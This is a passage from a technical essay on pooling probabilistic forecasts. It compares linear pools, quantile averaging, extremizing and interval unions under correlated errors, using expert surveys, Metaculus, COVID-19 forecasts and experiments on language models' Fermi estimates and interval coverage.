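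Overconfidence lowers the factor further. Suppose each model treats its clue as if the error variance were 0.25 instead of 1, as in the overconfident case above. Its log-odds are then four times too large, and the right factor is $n_{\text{eff}}/4$. For ten forecasts this is 2.5 at a correlation of 0, which calls for extremizing, but 0.45 at 0.5 and 0.27 at 0.9, which call for strong shrinking. Platt scaling is attractive here because its slope estimates the combined effect of correlation and overconfidence from past outcomes, so neither has to be measured separately.

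### Taking the union

Each calibrated forecast in this model has a 90% interval 3.29 wide. With ten forecasts, the union of these intervals is on average wider by $3.08\sqrt{1-r}$, which is the typical distance between the highest and lowest midpoints. The table compares this with the width that a correct 90% interval around the average would have. (The union and the envelope are almost always the same here.)

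| Correlation | Average width of the union | Correct width | Coverage of the union, calibrated forecasts | Coverage of the union, overconfident forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4 | 1.0 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 2.4 | 99.9% | 98% |
| 0.9 | 4.3 | 3.1 | 97% | 82% |
| 0.99 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 93% | 67% |
| 1 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 90% | 59% |

As the correlation approaches 1, the intervals move together and the union's coverage falls toward that of a single interval. For overconfident forecasts with a correlation of 0.9, the union's coverage is 82%, which is better than the linear pool's 68% but still well short of 90%.

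The union's extra width comes entirely from errors that the forecasts don't share, which averaging would mostly have removed. The union therefore adds the most width when the average is most accurate, and almost none when the shared error is largest, which is when extra width is most needed.

### Votes and the error floor

Sometimes each model answers only true or false. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, study how to choose a group of language models for such questions. They use a Gaussian copula, which describes how errors coincide separately from how often each model errs. Each model has a hidden score on each question,

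$$Z_j = \sqrt{r}\,U + \sqrt{1-r}\,\xi_j,$$

where $U$ is common to all the models, $\xi_j$ belongs to model $j$, and both are standard normal. Model $j$ gives the wrong answer if $Z_j$ falls below a threshold $\tau$. For a model with accuracy $\alpha$, the threshold is $\tau = \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)$. A low $U$ means that the question is hard for everyone.

Once $U$ is fixed, the models err independently, each with probability

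$$p(U) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau - \sqrt{r}\,U}{\sqrt{1-r}}\right).$$

In a very large group, the share of wrong answers is almost exactly $p(U)$, so the majority is wrong when $p(U)$ is above one half. This happens when $U$ is below $\tau/\sqrt r$. The majority's error rate therefore approaches

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt r}\right).$$

Turkmen and colleagues prove that no other way of combining the answers can do better under these assumptions. If every model is 80% accurate, the error floor is 0.4% at a correlation of 0.1, 12% at 0.5 and 19% at 0.9. At a correlation of 1, the floor is 20%, the error rate of a single model.

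Their theorem is about the error rate, but the model also determines how confident a user should be in a vote. If a share $v$ of a very large group says yes, the log-odds of yes are

$$\frac{2\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\,\sqrt{1-r}\;\Phi^{-1}(v)}{r}.$$

Suppose 90% of the models say yes and each is 80% accurate. The probability of yes is then 95% at a correlation of 0.5, but only 68% at 0.9. The second figure is lower than a single model's accuracy because strongly correlated models usually agree almost completely, so a 90% majority suggests that the question is unusually difficult. The share of votes can therefore understate or overstate the probability.

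The analysis also suggests how to choose models. If errors were independent, the best group of a given size would contain the most accurate models. With correlated errors, Turkmen and colleagues instead add one model at a time, choosing the one whose answers add the most information about the truth to what the earlier models' answers provide. They tested this with twelve models on medical exam questions turned into true/false statements. Their method picked five models from four developers, while the four most accurate models were all from OpenAI.

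The benefit was small. Their five models had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate, and the best single model was wrong on about 17% of the questions. On a general-knowledge test, the error rate of their groups fell to 14.1% with six models and then rose to about 17% with all thirteen. Turkmen and colleagues used past questions to learn how to interpret each combination of answers, and thirteen models can produce 8,192 combinations, more than the 8,000 examples they had. The error floor doesn't explain the rise, because it would only stop further improvement.

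### When the assumptions fail

If all the error variances are equal, the formula for $V$ is exact even when correlations differ between pairs, as long as $r$ is their average over all pairs. This is because the variance of a plain average depends on the correlations only through their sum. Whether the correlations are equal matters a lot for choosing weights, however. Diebold and colleagues show that equal weights are optimal under squared error when all variances and correlations are equal, and Krüger gives a similar condition for other kernel scores. Models from one developer tend to make more similar errors than models from different developers, which breaks the equal-correlation condition.

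Suppose five models each have an error variance of 1. Four are from one family, and their errors have correlations of 0.8 with one another and 0.4 with the fifth model's. The plain average of all five has an error variance of 0.71. Averaging just one member of the family with the outsider gives 0.70, so the other three models make the plain average slightly worse. The best weights give the outsider 43% and split the rest equally among the family, which lowers the variance to 0.66. The psychologist Robin Hogarth reached a similar conclusion about human experts in 1978. As Broomell and Budescu describe it in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, adding experts who lower the group's average correlation is more valuable than adding the most accurate ones.

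The variance formulas hold for any error distribution, but the coverage figures, the extremizing factor and the error floor all depend on normal distributions. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) uses a different model, in which all the agents are right or wrong together with probability $\rho$ and otherwise err independently, so any two agents' errors have correlation $\rho$. In the copula model, a hidden correlation of 0.5 between models with 80% accuracy produces a correlation of only about 0.29 between their actual errors. With 80% accuracy and $\rho$ set to 0.29, the paper's model has the same pairwise error correlations, but a very large group would be wrong on about 6% of questions instead of 12%. The error floor therefore can't be calculated from accuracy and pairwise correlations alone.

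The copula seems to describe real language models fairly well. Turkmen and colleagues fitted it to pairs of models on the medical questions, and it closely reproduced how often larger groups of models failed together. The fitted correlations averaged 0.55 on those questions and 0.90 on film reviews. These are correlations between hidden scores, so they shouldn't go directly into the formula for the effective number.

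The riskiest assumption is probably that the correlation is the same on every question. If ten calibrated forecasts have errors that are independent on half of the questions and identical on the other half, the average correlation is 0.5 and $V$ is 0.55, which is the correct average variance. But a 90% interval based on that variance covers the truth almost always on the first half and only 78% of the time on the second. For yes/no questions, the right factors would be 10 on the first half and 1 on the second, so using 1.8 throughout would be wrong for both.

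In this example the forecasts disagree only on the questions where their average is most accurate, so widening the interval whenever they disagree would be a mistake. If the correlation were constant and some questions were harder than others, disagreement would signal larger errors, and widening the interval would be right. Past questions with known answers can show which pattern a group of models follows.

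## Field data: human experts and statistical forecasting models

Economists, epidemiologists and other experts have published forecasts for decades, and many of the outcomes are now known. These records show how each pooling rule would have done on real questions.

### Surveys of economists

Each quarter, the US Survey of Professional Forecasters asks economists how likely growth and inflation are to fall in each of several ranges. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* compared the two methods on these forecasts. Quantile averaging did better than probability averaging (the linear pool), both when the linear pool was overconfident and when it was underconfident.

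Taylor and Meng repeated the comparison with data through 2023 and added the European Central Bank's survey. The table gives the average CRPS in percentage points (lower is better). They fitted the angle for angular averaging, the compromise between the two rules, using data from earlier quarters.

| Forecast | Linear pool | Quantile averaging | Angular averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| US growth | 0.380 | 0.381 | 0.378 |
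| US inflation | 0.364 | 0.359 | 0.358 |
| Euro area growth | 0.804 | 0.814 | 0.804 |
| Euro area inflation | 0.669 | 0.679 | 0.669 |
| Euro area unemployment | 0.226 | 0.232 | 0.228 |

Quantile averaging is now ahead only for US inflation, and no gap between the rules is larger than 3%. The small gaps make sense because economists tend to make the same mistakes. In Diebold and colleagues' model of the US panel, disagreement about growth is at most about a fifth of the error variance, so it makes little difference whether a rule counts it as uncertainty or ignores it.

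### Cooke's 49 expert panels

Cooke used studies in which experts estimated uncertain quantities on subjects such as ice sheets, tobacco and political violence. The experts also answered calibration questions, which came from their own field and had known answers. The data cover 49 studies, 530 experts and 580 calibration questions.

Cooke tested whether the true answers fell above, below and inside the stated intervals about as often as they should. Many of the studies had only ten calibration questions, so the test is lenient. A calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals would miss about one answer in ten, but a forecaster who misses four can still pass at the 5% level if two answers fall above the intervals and two below. A forecaster who misses five always fails.

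Quantile averaging failed at the 5% level in 28 studies and at the much stricter 0.1% level in 15. The linear pool failed at the 5% level in two studies and at the 0.1% level in one. Cooke also tried a linear pool that gives more weight to experts who did well on the calibration questions.

| Measure | Linear pool | Quantile averaging | Performance-weighted pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies failed at the 5% level | 2 | 28 | 3 |
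| Studies failed at the 0.1% level | 1 | 15 | 1 |
| Average p-value (higher is better) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Average sharpness (higher is sharper) | 0.49 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Typical relative error of the median | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.38 |

The weighted pool's p-values are flattering because the same questions set the weights and tested the result.

The last row shows a separate problem with quantile averaging. The combined median is roughly the average of the experts' medians, so one extreme answer can ruin it. The table gives the geometric mean of the relative errors, which limits the effect of such cases. The arithmetic mean was 3.8 for the linear pool and 1,472 for averaged medians.

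Quantile averaging still beat the linear pool in about 15 of the 49 studies on Cooke's combined score, which is the p-value multiplied by the sharpness. The two methods' average scores were almost equal, at 0.14 and 0.15, because quantile averaging tended to do either very well or very badly.

It is hard to predict which will happen, because the number of experts, the number of questions and the sharpness of the most confident expert all correlated only weakly with the p-value. Cooke compares two studies whose experts were about equally sharp and often gave intervals that didn't overlap. Quantile averaging passed easily in one (p = 0.45) and failed in the other (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁰), while the linear pool passed in both.

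### Why the surveys and the panels disagree

The main reason is probably that the individual experts were so overconfident. Only 140 of Cooke's 530 experts (26%) passed the 5% test, even though it is forgiving. When experts are this overconfident, quantile averaging often produces a distribution that is still too narrow. The linear pool widens the distribution to reflect disagreement between experts, and this was enough to pass the test in most of the studies.

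The evidence on the economists is less direct. Their linear pool was sometimes underconfident, even though they disagree too little for pooling to widen their forecasts much, so they were probably less overconfident than Cooke's experts.

The two sets of results also use different measures. A forecast that is somewhat too narrow can fail Cooke's calibration test and still get a good CRPS. But the difference in measures doesn't explain the 15 failures at the 0.1% level or the larger errors in the medians.

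### COVID-19 deaths

During the epidemic, the COVID-19 Forecast Hub first combined forecasts by quantile averaging, then switched to the median in mid-July 2020 and to a weighted quantile average after mid-November 2021. Its curators also removed clearly unrealistic forecasts before combining the rest.

Taylor and Meng tested the alternatives on forecasts of weekly deaths in the United States as a whole, the 50 states and the District of Columbia. They fitted any adjustable settings on earlier weeks and scored the results over 74 weeks using a quantile-based approximation of the CRPS. The table shows how much better or worse each rule was than the equally weighted linear pool.

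| Rule | National deaths | All 52 series |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile averaging | +5.5% | −5.0% |
| Median | +3.7% | +1.9% |
| Angular averaging, fitted angle | +4.8% | +0.8% |
| Angular averaging, fixed at 67.5° | +5.3% | +1.4% |
| Linear pool after outer trimming | +5.6% | +2.8% |
| Weighted linear pool | +6.8% | +2.0% |
| Weighted quantile averaging | +12.1% | −1.0% |
| Weighted angular averaging | +11.6% | +2.7% |
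| Weighted linear pool, beta-transformed | +14.6% | −1.4% |

The hub's switch to the median looks like a good decision, since the median scored about 7% better than quantile averaging over all 52 series. The later switch is harder to judge because Taylor and Meng used different weights from the hub's. They weighted each team by its past accuracy, which improved both averages, but their weighted quantile average still did worse than the simple median over all the series.

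The ranking of the two averages depends on the series. Quantile averaging did better on national deaths but worse on average across the states, even though many of the same teams forecast both. The beta transformation was the best rule nationally but did worse than the plain linear pool overall. Testing the rules only on national deaths would have led to a poor choice for the states.

Refitting the angle every week did worse than fixing it at 67.5°, but the comparison is a little unfair because 67.5° was the best of several angles that Taylor and Meng tried. They had only ten weeks of data for the first fit.

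The best rule can also differ between parts of the same distribution. Over all 52 series, quantile averaging was worse than the linear pool for most quantiles but better for the extreme upper ones. Yu, Taylor and Meng found in *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining* that the relative performance of the two rules changes gradually from one end of the distribution to the other. Their method, radial averaging, averages along lines that fan out from a few fixed points, so it can average quantiles in the tails and probabilities in the middle. Depending on where the points are, the combined distribution can be narrower than the one from quantile averaging or wider than the one from the linear pool.

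### Statistical models of prices and exchange rates

Statistical models produce far more forecasts than surveys do, which makes small differences easier to detect. Taylor and Meng forecast Nordic electricity prices for every hour of the day over four years. When they combined three models, the average CRPS was 1.79 euros per megawatt-hour for the linear pool, 1.81 for quantile averaging and 1.78 for angular averaging. Angular averaging was significantly better than the linear pool for 16 of the 24 hours and better than quantile averaging for 22.

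Weighting the models by past accuracy mattered more than the choice of rule, and lowered all three scores to between 1.71 and 1.72. With a fourth, better model included, the equally weighted linear pool scored 1.731, slightly worse than that model alone (1.728).

Earlier results on electricity prices are mixed. Taylor and Meng cite two studies that found the linear pool more accurate and one that found quantile averaging more accurate. Fakoor and colleagues mention that methods close to simple quantile averaging have won several forecasting competitions. They suggest this could be because sophisticated alternatives were lacking, or because the problems were so hard that simple methods did about as well as complex ones.

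Agrawal and O'Sullivan (2026), in *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts*, show what can be gained by combining models with different weaknesses. They forecast British electricity prices for every hour of 2025 with a neural network, a random forest and a standard regression benchmark. Their combination is a form of quantile averaging with separate weights at each quantile, refitted every week. (They did not test a linear pool.)

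| Forecast | CRPS (£/MWh) | Coverage of 90% intervals | Interval score | Coverage when the price exceeded £200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 5.59 | 89.5% | 51.2 | 12% |
| Random forest | 5.85 | 91.7% | 47.8 | 71% |
| Regression benchmark | 6.52 | 89.3% | 71.2 | 6% |
| Combination of all three | 5.14 | 90.0% | 44.1 | 65% |

All three models had about the right coverage overall, but two of them missed nearly every price spike. The forest builds its forecasts from past prices, including past spikes, while the network learned a smooth distribution that was more accurate in the center. The fitted weights were therefore higher for the forest in the tails and for the network in the center.

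Agrawal and O'Sullivan used conformal prediction to adjust the network's intervals based on recent errors. This brought overall coverage to exactly 90% but raised coverage of the spikes only from 12% to 19%. The adjustment widens every hour's interval by the same amount, so it can't help predict when a spike will occur.

The last column is weaker evidence than the interval score because it covers only 52 hours, all of them with extreme outcomes. Even a perfect forecaster's 90% intervals could miss more than 10% of such hours, and judging forecasts only on extreme outcomes favors models that always predict extremes. The combination also did best on the interval score, which covers every hour of the year.

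Recalibrating a pool that is already calibrated brings little benefit. Wu and Griffin combined 32 models of monthly exchange rates in a weighted linear pool. The pool showed no significant miscalibration on a standard test for any of the nine currencies. None of the recalibration methods improved the log score significantly, and a few made it significantly worse. This doesn't contradict the theorem that pooling calibrated forecasts produces an underconfident forecast, since the models may have been slightly overconfident, or may have disagreed very little because all 32 used the same economic predictor.

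Their pool of four inflation models was miscalibrated, mainly because it predicted too much inflation. Recalibrating it helped, mostly with the intervals. A beta transformation that they updated every quarter improved the score of the 95% intervals by about 9% but hardly changed the CRPS.

### Geopolitical tournaments

Much of the evidence for extremizing comes from a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency started in 2011. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for political and economic events around the world. Baron and colleagues, several of whom helped lead the winning team, report that the pooled probabilities matched reality better after extremizing.

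Ville Satopää, Baron and others compared pooling rules on 69 of the tournament's questions, with forecasts from about 1,300 people. The log-odds mean had a better Brier score than the plain mean and the median, and the extremized log-odds mean scored best. The best extremizing factor was between about 1.16 and 3.92.

That range is too wide to be much of a guide. A pooled forecast of 70% becomes 73% with the lowest factor and 97% with the highest. Fitting the factor to questions that have already resolved also overstates how well extremizing would have done with a factor chosen in advance.

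Extremizing can also amplify a majority's mistake. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (Powell, Satopää and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that attending to contrarian minorities can improve the pooled forecast. Earlier methods found these minorities by asking forecasters extra questions about their own abilities. The paper proposes a simpler method that adjusts the extremized mean for skew.

### Metaculus

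Metaculus, where anyone can give a probability and update it later, has data on many more questions. The next table shows how the rules would have scored on 899 yes/no questions that had resolved by the end of 2021. In the first two columns of scores, every forecaster has equal weight, and in the last two, recent forecasts have more weight.

| Rule | Brier, equal weights | Log score, equal weights | Brier, recent forecasts favored | Log score, recent forecasts favored |
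|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.138 | 0.439 | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.418 | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Log-odds mean | 0.130 | 0.410 | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Plain mean, extremized by 1.6 | 0.127 | 0.399 | 0.112 | 0.355 |
| Log-odds mean, extremized by about 1.5 | 0.126 | 0.391 | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Log-odds mean, extremized by about √3 | 0.126 | 0.393 | 0.111 | 0.351 |
| The same, but away from the base rate | 0.120 | 0.377 | 0.106 | 0.340 |

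The factors of 1.5 and 1.6 are roughly the best in hindsight. Neyman and Roughgarden's factor of about √3 did almost as well without any fitting to these questions.

Favoring recent forecasts helped more than changing the type of average or fitting an extremizing factor. It lowered the Brier score of the log-odds mean by 0.014, compared with about 0.005 for extremizing. This is to be expected, since old forecasts leave out later news.

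In the table, the log-odds mean beats the plain mean mostly because it gives more extreme answers. With recent forecasts favored, the difference in log score is 0.022, but extremizing both means by their best factors reduces it to 0.005. The plain mean needs a slightly larger factor to give similarly extreme answers.

Too much extremizing made forecasts worse. On an earlier set of 847 questions, extremizing the log-odds mean by a factor of 2.5 worsened its log score from 0.371 to 0.387, though its Brier score, which penalizes confident errors less heavily, hardly changed.

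Extremizing away from the base rate gave the best result. Only 36% of the questions resolved yes, so 0.5 was a poor starting point. The comparison was unfair because this version used the 36% figure, which forecasters could not have known in advance. But the rate seems to have been fairly stable over time, so an estimate from earlier questions might have worked nearly as well. Peker and Wilkening (2024), in *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs*, similarly warn that extremizing away from 0.5 can cause problems when forecasters share a biased prior.

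A serious objection to all of these gains from extremizing is that they may only reflect the underconfidence of older forecasts. By Metaculus's own measure, its forecasts were 22% underconfident before 2020 but only 4% underconfident from 2020 on. Extremizing would improve the older forecasts, but that is no reason to expect it to improve new ones. Unless past forecasts were perfectly calibrated, some factor chosen in hindsight will always appear to improve them.

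A fairer test is to choose the factor on the previous 100 resolved questions and apply it to the next one. Over roughly the last 200 questions, this method performed almost the same as the log-odds mean and the median. But a fixed factor of 1.5 still improved scores on the most recent 330 questions, so the benefit may not have disappeared completely.

The benefit may also be smaller on Metaculus than in a group whose members can't see each other's forecasts. Metaculus users can see the community's forecast before they give their own, so each forecast may already include much of what the others know.

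### One factor, several possible causes

A field test applies every rule to the same forecasts, so it fairly shows which one worked best for that group on those questions. It can't show why, because correlation, skill and calibration all vary together. For example, better forecasters may be less overconfident and may also read the same sources.

Suppose the best factor for a group of 80 forecasters is 1.55, as it was for Metaculus with recent forecasts favored. In the simple model of correlated clues, the right factor is the effective number of forecasters divided by how many times too large their log-odds are. At least three different groups would fit:

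| Correlation of errors | Effective number | Individual log-odds | Best factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 1.55 | right size | 1.55 |
| 0.31 | 3.1 | twice too large | 1.55 |
| 1 | 1 | about two thirds of the right size | 1.55 |

If every forecaster became calibrated and the correlation did not change, the best factor would stay at 1.55 in the first group, rise to 3.1 in the second and fall to 1 in the third. The critics of extremizing on Metaculus think its forecasters were most like the third group.

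## Controlled experiments: numerical estimates and ranges from language models

Experiments on language models can separate the correlation of errors from skill and calibration, which field data can't do. A researcher can ask the same model one question hundreds of times and see how much of the error is common to all the answers.

### One model, hundreds of answers

Fortuna and Bertalanič combined estimates from 15 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Before seeing any teammate's work, the models gave 2.51 million answers to 529 Fermi problems, and a typical model answered each problem about 350 times. The team's answer was the geometric mean of its members' estimates. This is a plain average on a logarithmic scale, so the formula for shared and own error applies directly.

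The errors are in orders of magnitude, so an answer ten times too large has an error of 1. The questions were hard for these models. Depending on the model, a single answer was within half an order of magnitude (a factor of about three) of the truth on 12% to 34% of questions, and off by more than a factor of 100 on 30% to 63%.

Fortuna and Bertalanič estimated each model's shared error on a question by averaging all its errors on that question. They then compared the variance of these averages between questions with the variance of the answers within a question. The shared part made up 79% to 99% of the total variance across the models, with a median of 90.6%. At that median, the effective-number formula makes thirty answers equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones.

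Teams of thirty had a median error 1.7% lower than that of a single answer, and the largest reduction was 5.4%. (An effective number of 1.1 means that the squared error falls by about 9%. The 1.7% refers to the average absolute error, which gives less weight to answers that are far off.) If the answers to each question had scattered around the truth instead of a wrong value, the same teams would have reduced the error by 74% to 79%.

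After subtracting the shared error, two teammates' errors were almost uncorrelated, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03. Averaging therefore removed about as much of the answers' individual error as it could, but that error was small to begin with.

Some of the shared error arises because every model overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the crossover typically at about two million. But this pattern explains only 17% of the shared variance for the median model. Mistakes in the answer key don't explain much either, since removing the 29 suspicious questions changed the models' average error per question by about 5%.

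The results were similar on 500 questions from the Science Olympiad, a school competition, where 89% of the error variance was shared and teams of thirty reduced the error by 1.0%. A third set had only 15 questions, which asked how many objects fit in a container. The median reduction was again small, at 2.1%, but one model, gpt-oss-20b, reduced its error by 22%. Only 19% of its error variance was shared, so the formula predicts a large gain. *Probing LLM World Models* (2025) used the same kind of question and took the median of 30 sampled answers. It found large gains for weak models and none for the strongest.

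### Mixing, temperature and recalibration

Fortuna and Bertalanič then tried several ways to reduce the shared error. Mixing models helped somewhat. Single answers from two different models had an error correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.91 for two answers from the same model. At a correlation of 0.59, thirty answers are worth about 1.65 independent ones.

Teams of five different models with similar accuracy had 6.6% lower error than the average single-model team. But none of the 4,928 mixtures significantly beat a team made up entirely of gpt-oss-20b, the most accurate model. Among five-model mixtures, the team's error depended almost entirely on how accurate its members were (a correlation of 0.98) and hardly at all on how correlated their errors were (−0.10).

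Choosing models whose errors differ is sound advice when the candidates are about equally good, but these models differed too much in skill for it to help much. Choosing models from different families would not have helped much either, because models from the same family were no more alike in their errors than other pairs. On average, all 15 models overestimated answers below a million and underestimated answers above a billion, so no weighted average of them can be unbiased in those ranges.

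Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words. Raising it from 0.4 to 1.0 increased the typical spread of the answers from 0.10 to 0.44 orders of magnitude but changed the team's error by about 1% at most. This is a problem for any rule that treats spread as uncertainty, because a user can make the answers look four times as uncertain by changing a setting that hardly affects their accuracy.

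Fortuna and Bertalanič used known answers to recalibrate the models' estimates. They fitted a straight line on nine tenths of the questions to predict the logarithm of the true value from the model's average logarithmic estimate, then tested it on the rest. With this correction, a team of thirty had an error 4.3% below that of a single answer, compared with 1.5% without it. The line removed each model's overall tendency to answer too high or too low, but it left the error specific to each question unchanged.

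In one attempted fix, the models only listed the factors to multiply and a calculator did the arithmetic. The team's error rose by about half an order of magnitude. The models were choosing bad factors, so accurate multiplication didn't help.

Eleven of the 15 models had fewer than 15 billion parameters, and all of them answered at limited length with their extended reasoning modes off. Fermi problems are only one type of question. The nine-tenths figure may not apply to frontier models or to questions for which a model can look up evidence.

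### Frontier models may share less error

*Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd* (Brenne and Meske, 2026) put eight questions to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, thirty times each. Five were Fermi problems, and three asked for a forecast from an unnamed company's past figures. On the median question, averaging a model's thirty answers reduced the percentage error by 18% for GPT-5, 36% for Gemini and 2% for Claude.

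In their tables, the standard deviation of the answers was larger than the error of their average on six of the eight questions for GPT-5, seven for Gemini and two for Claude. In the Fermi study, by contrast, shared error was typically about three times as large as an answer's own error. So shared error was probably a much smaller fraction of the total for GPT-5 and Gemini on these questions than for the small models in that study. Eight questions are too few to estimate that fraction, and a few extreme answers can inflate the standard deviation because these estimates are not on a logarithmic scale.

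Combining different models works best when they err in opposite directions. Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026) asked three models to estimate people's weights, objects' weights and product prices from photographs in *Wisdom of the Machines*. Sampling one model at higher temperatures brought no significant benefit, but the median of one answer from each model beat 68% of the individual answers on average. In one example, two models guessed a person's weight too low and the third guessed too high, so the median was closer to the truth than any single model usually was.

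### How far stated intervals fall short

In practice, the intervals a model produces are much too narrow to cover the error its answers share.

| Test | Stated level | Share of intervals that contain the truth |
|---|---|---|
| FermiEval, three low-cost commercial models | 99% | 65% on average |
| QuantSightBench, eleven models | 90% | 62% to 79% |
| Population statistics, eleven models | 95% | 9% to 44% |
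| The eight questions above, three models | 90% | 54% to 74% |

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) introduces FermiEval, which uses Science Olympiad questions whose answers are powers of ten. Asking for a higher confidence level made little difference to how often the intervals contained the true answer. GPT-4o-mini's intervals contained it 63% of the time at a stated confidence of 90%, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%.

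Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model uses only a random slice of its distribution each time it answers and treats that slice as the whole. If so, pooling its answers could recover the full distribution. They prove that if you ask many times for a 90% interval, the 5th percentile of the lower ends and the 95th percentile of the upper ends approach the ends of the correct 90% interval for the model's full distribution. This rule resembles the envelope but ignores the most extreme ends. It relies on the full distribution being right, which it isn't if the model is confidently wrong about the question.

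More recent models do better. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested models on 1,000 questions about quantities in the news, such as the size of the silver shortage in 2025. The models could search about 320,000 older news articles. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best coverage at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%, all more than 10 points below 90%. Newer models' ranges generally contained the true value more often than those of older models from the same developer, so the gap may have narrowed since.

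Coverage also depended on the size of the answer. Most models' intervals contained more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of answers above 100,000. Stating the confidence level in the prompt helped. GPT-5.4's intervals contained 75% of answers when the prompt asked for a 90% interval, and 68% when it did not specify a level.

The lowest figures come from *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026), in which models estimated statistics such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. More reasoning effort did not consistently improve coverage there. In QuantSightBench, it helped some models, raising Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73%, but did not help GPT-5.1.

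*OpenEstimate* (2025) collected complete distributions from frontier models for 178 statistics and found that these distributions were often no better than estimates based on a handful of real samples from the population.

The stated widths still contain useful information. In Brenne and Meske's data, an interval's relative width correlated with the estimate's relative error, with coefficients from 0.28 to 0.57. They warn that this may only mean that some questions were harder than others, but intervals should be wider on harder questions. This is a good reason to keep the relative widths and correct their overall size.

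Conformal prediction uses past questions to estimate how much to widen the intervals. Hobor and colleagues used 30% of their questions to find the widening factor, and coverage on the rest rose to nearly 95% in most cases. Epstein and colleagues brought the coverage of 99% intervals close to the target. The average interval score at that level fell from 293 to 119, so the gain in coverage far outweighed the extra width.

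### Tests that merge intervals

Very few experiments have merged ranges from language models, and most of them try only one merging rule. No published study seems to have compared the linear pool, quantile averaging and the union on the same set of distributions. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) compares linear with log-odds pooling, but for yes/no questions.

Liu merged the intervals of three text-rating models and recalibrated the result. Liu argues that the union of the intervals would be too wide and the intersection too narrow, but did not measure either. The results for the merged intervals are also hard to interpret. With one conformal method on a reading-comprehension dataset, the three models' own intervals covered 73%, 77% and 73% of the true ratings, and the merged intervals covered 74%, although recalibration should have guaranteed at least 90%. Most of the other merged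 figures are also close to the average of the three models' figures, so they are weak evidence that merging improved anything.

*Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh, Kurapath and Melkote, 2026) tested how well eight models could predict the performance of four algorithms that infer cause and effect, using 13 datasets. It averaged the models' predicted ranges over three wordings of the same prompt. The averaged ranges contained the true result only 15.9% of the time, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 39.4%.

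Ranges with randomly chosen ends had 36.5% coverage, better than seven of the eight models. The comparison favors these random ranges because they tend to be wide, since two random points on a scale are on average a third of its length apart. Venkatesh and colleagues did not report coverage for each wording separately, so the experiment can't show whether averaging over wordings helped, but it does show that averaging wasn't enough to fix bad ranges.

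*Scalable Delphi* (2026) used panels of experts simulated by language models to estimate how often AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks. The panelists' plausible ranges contained the true rate in 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

Brenne and Meske's data come closest to a direct comparison. For each question, they averaged the ends of thirty 90% intervals, and their tables also give the share of the thirty that contained the truth. You can use that share to work out whether the majority vote, the union and the intersection would have contained it too.

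| Source of the thirty intervals | Single interval | Averaged endpoints | Majority vote | Union | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74% | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66% | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Ten from each model | 71% | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

For a single model, averaging the endpoints gave about the same coverage as using one interval, or slightly better. Mixing the models looks more promising, but a rule with a true coverage of only 75% would also get all eight right about one time in ten. The intersection is clearly a bad choice for overconfident models. The union never missed, but the table doesn't show width, and the union of thirty intervals may be too wide to be useful.

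### What this means for the pooling rules

Suppose thirty samples come from one model and share 90% of their error variance, as in the Fermi study. If each sample's stated variance is correct, the linear pool is only about 5% wider than a single sample's distribution.

Overconfident samples gain a little more from the linear pool, because the same disagreement between samples is larger relative to their stated variance. The next table assumes normal errors and thirty samples, each with a stated 90% interval. Coverage before pooling is either GPT-4o-mini's 63% from FermiEval or Gemini 3.1 Pro's 79% from QuantSightBench. The shared parts of the errors are assumptions, since neither benchmark measured them.

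| Coverage of one sample | Shared part of the variance | Quantile averaging | Linear pool | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 0.9 | 65% | 72% | 89% |
| 79% | 0.9 | 81% | 85% | 95% |
| 63% | 0.5 | 79% | 96% | almost 100% |

When nine tenths of the variance is shared, neither average widens the weaker model's interval nearly enough to reach 90% coverage. The linear pool makes it about 15% wider, but it would need to be over 70% wider.

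The union's apparent success at 89% coverage is largely a coincidence, because coverage depends on how many samples the user collects. The union would cover 85% with ten samples and 92% with a hundred. For the better model, the union of thirty samples is already too wide.

GPT-5's answers to the eight questions suggest something closer to the last row. If only half of the error is shared, the linear pool is slightly too wide, even for the weaker model. The linear pool can therefore be much too narrow or slightly too wide, depending on how much of the error is shared, which you can't determine from the samples alone. Measuring this requires questions with known answers, which you can also use to correct the width of the merged interval directly.

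The conformal guarantee requires at least 99 such questions for a 99% interval and at least nine for a 90% interval. Many more would be better for Fermi problems, because their errors have much heavier tails than a normal distribution. The largest error in the Fermi study was 142 orders of magnitude.

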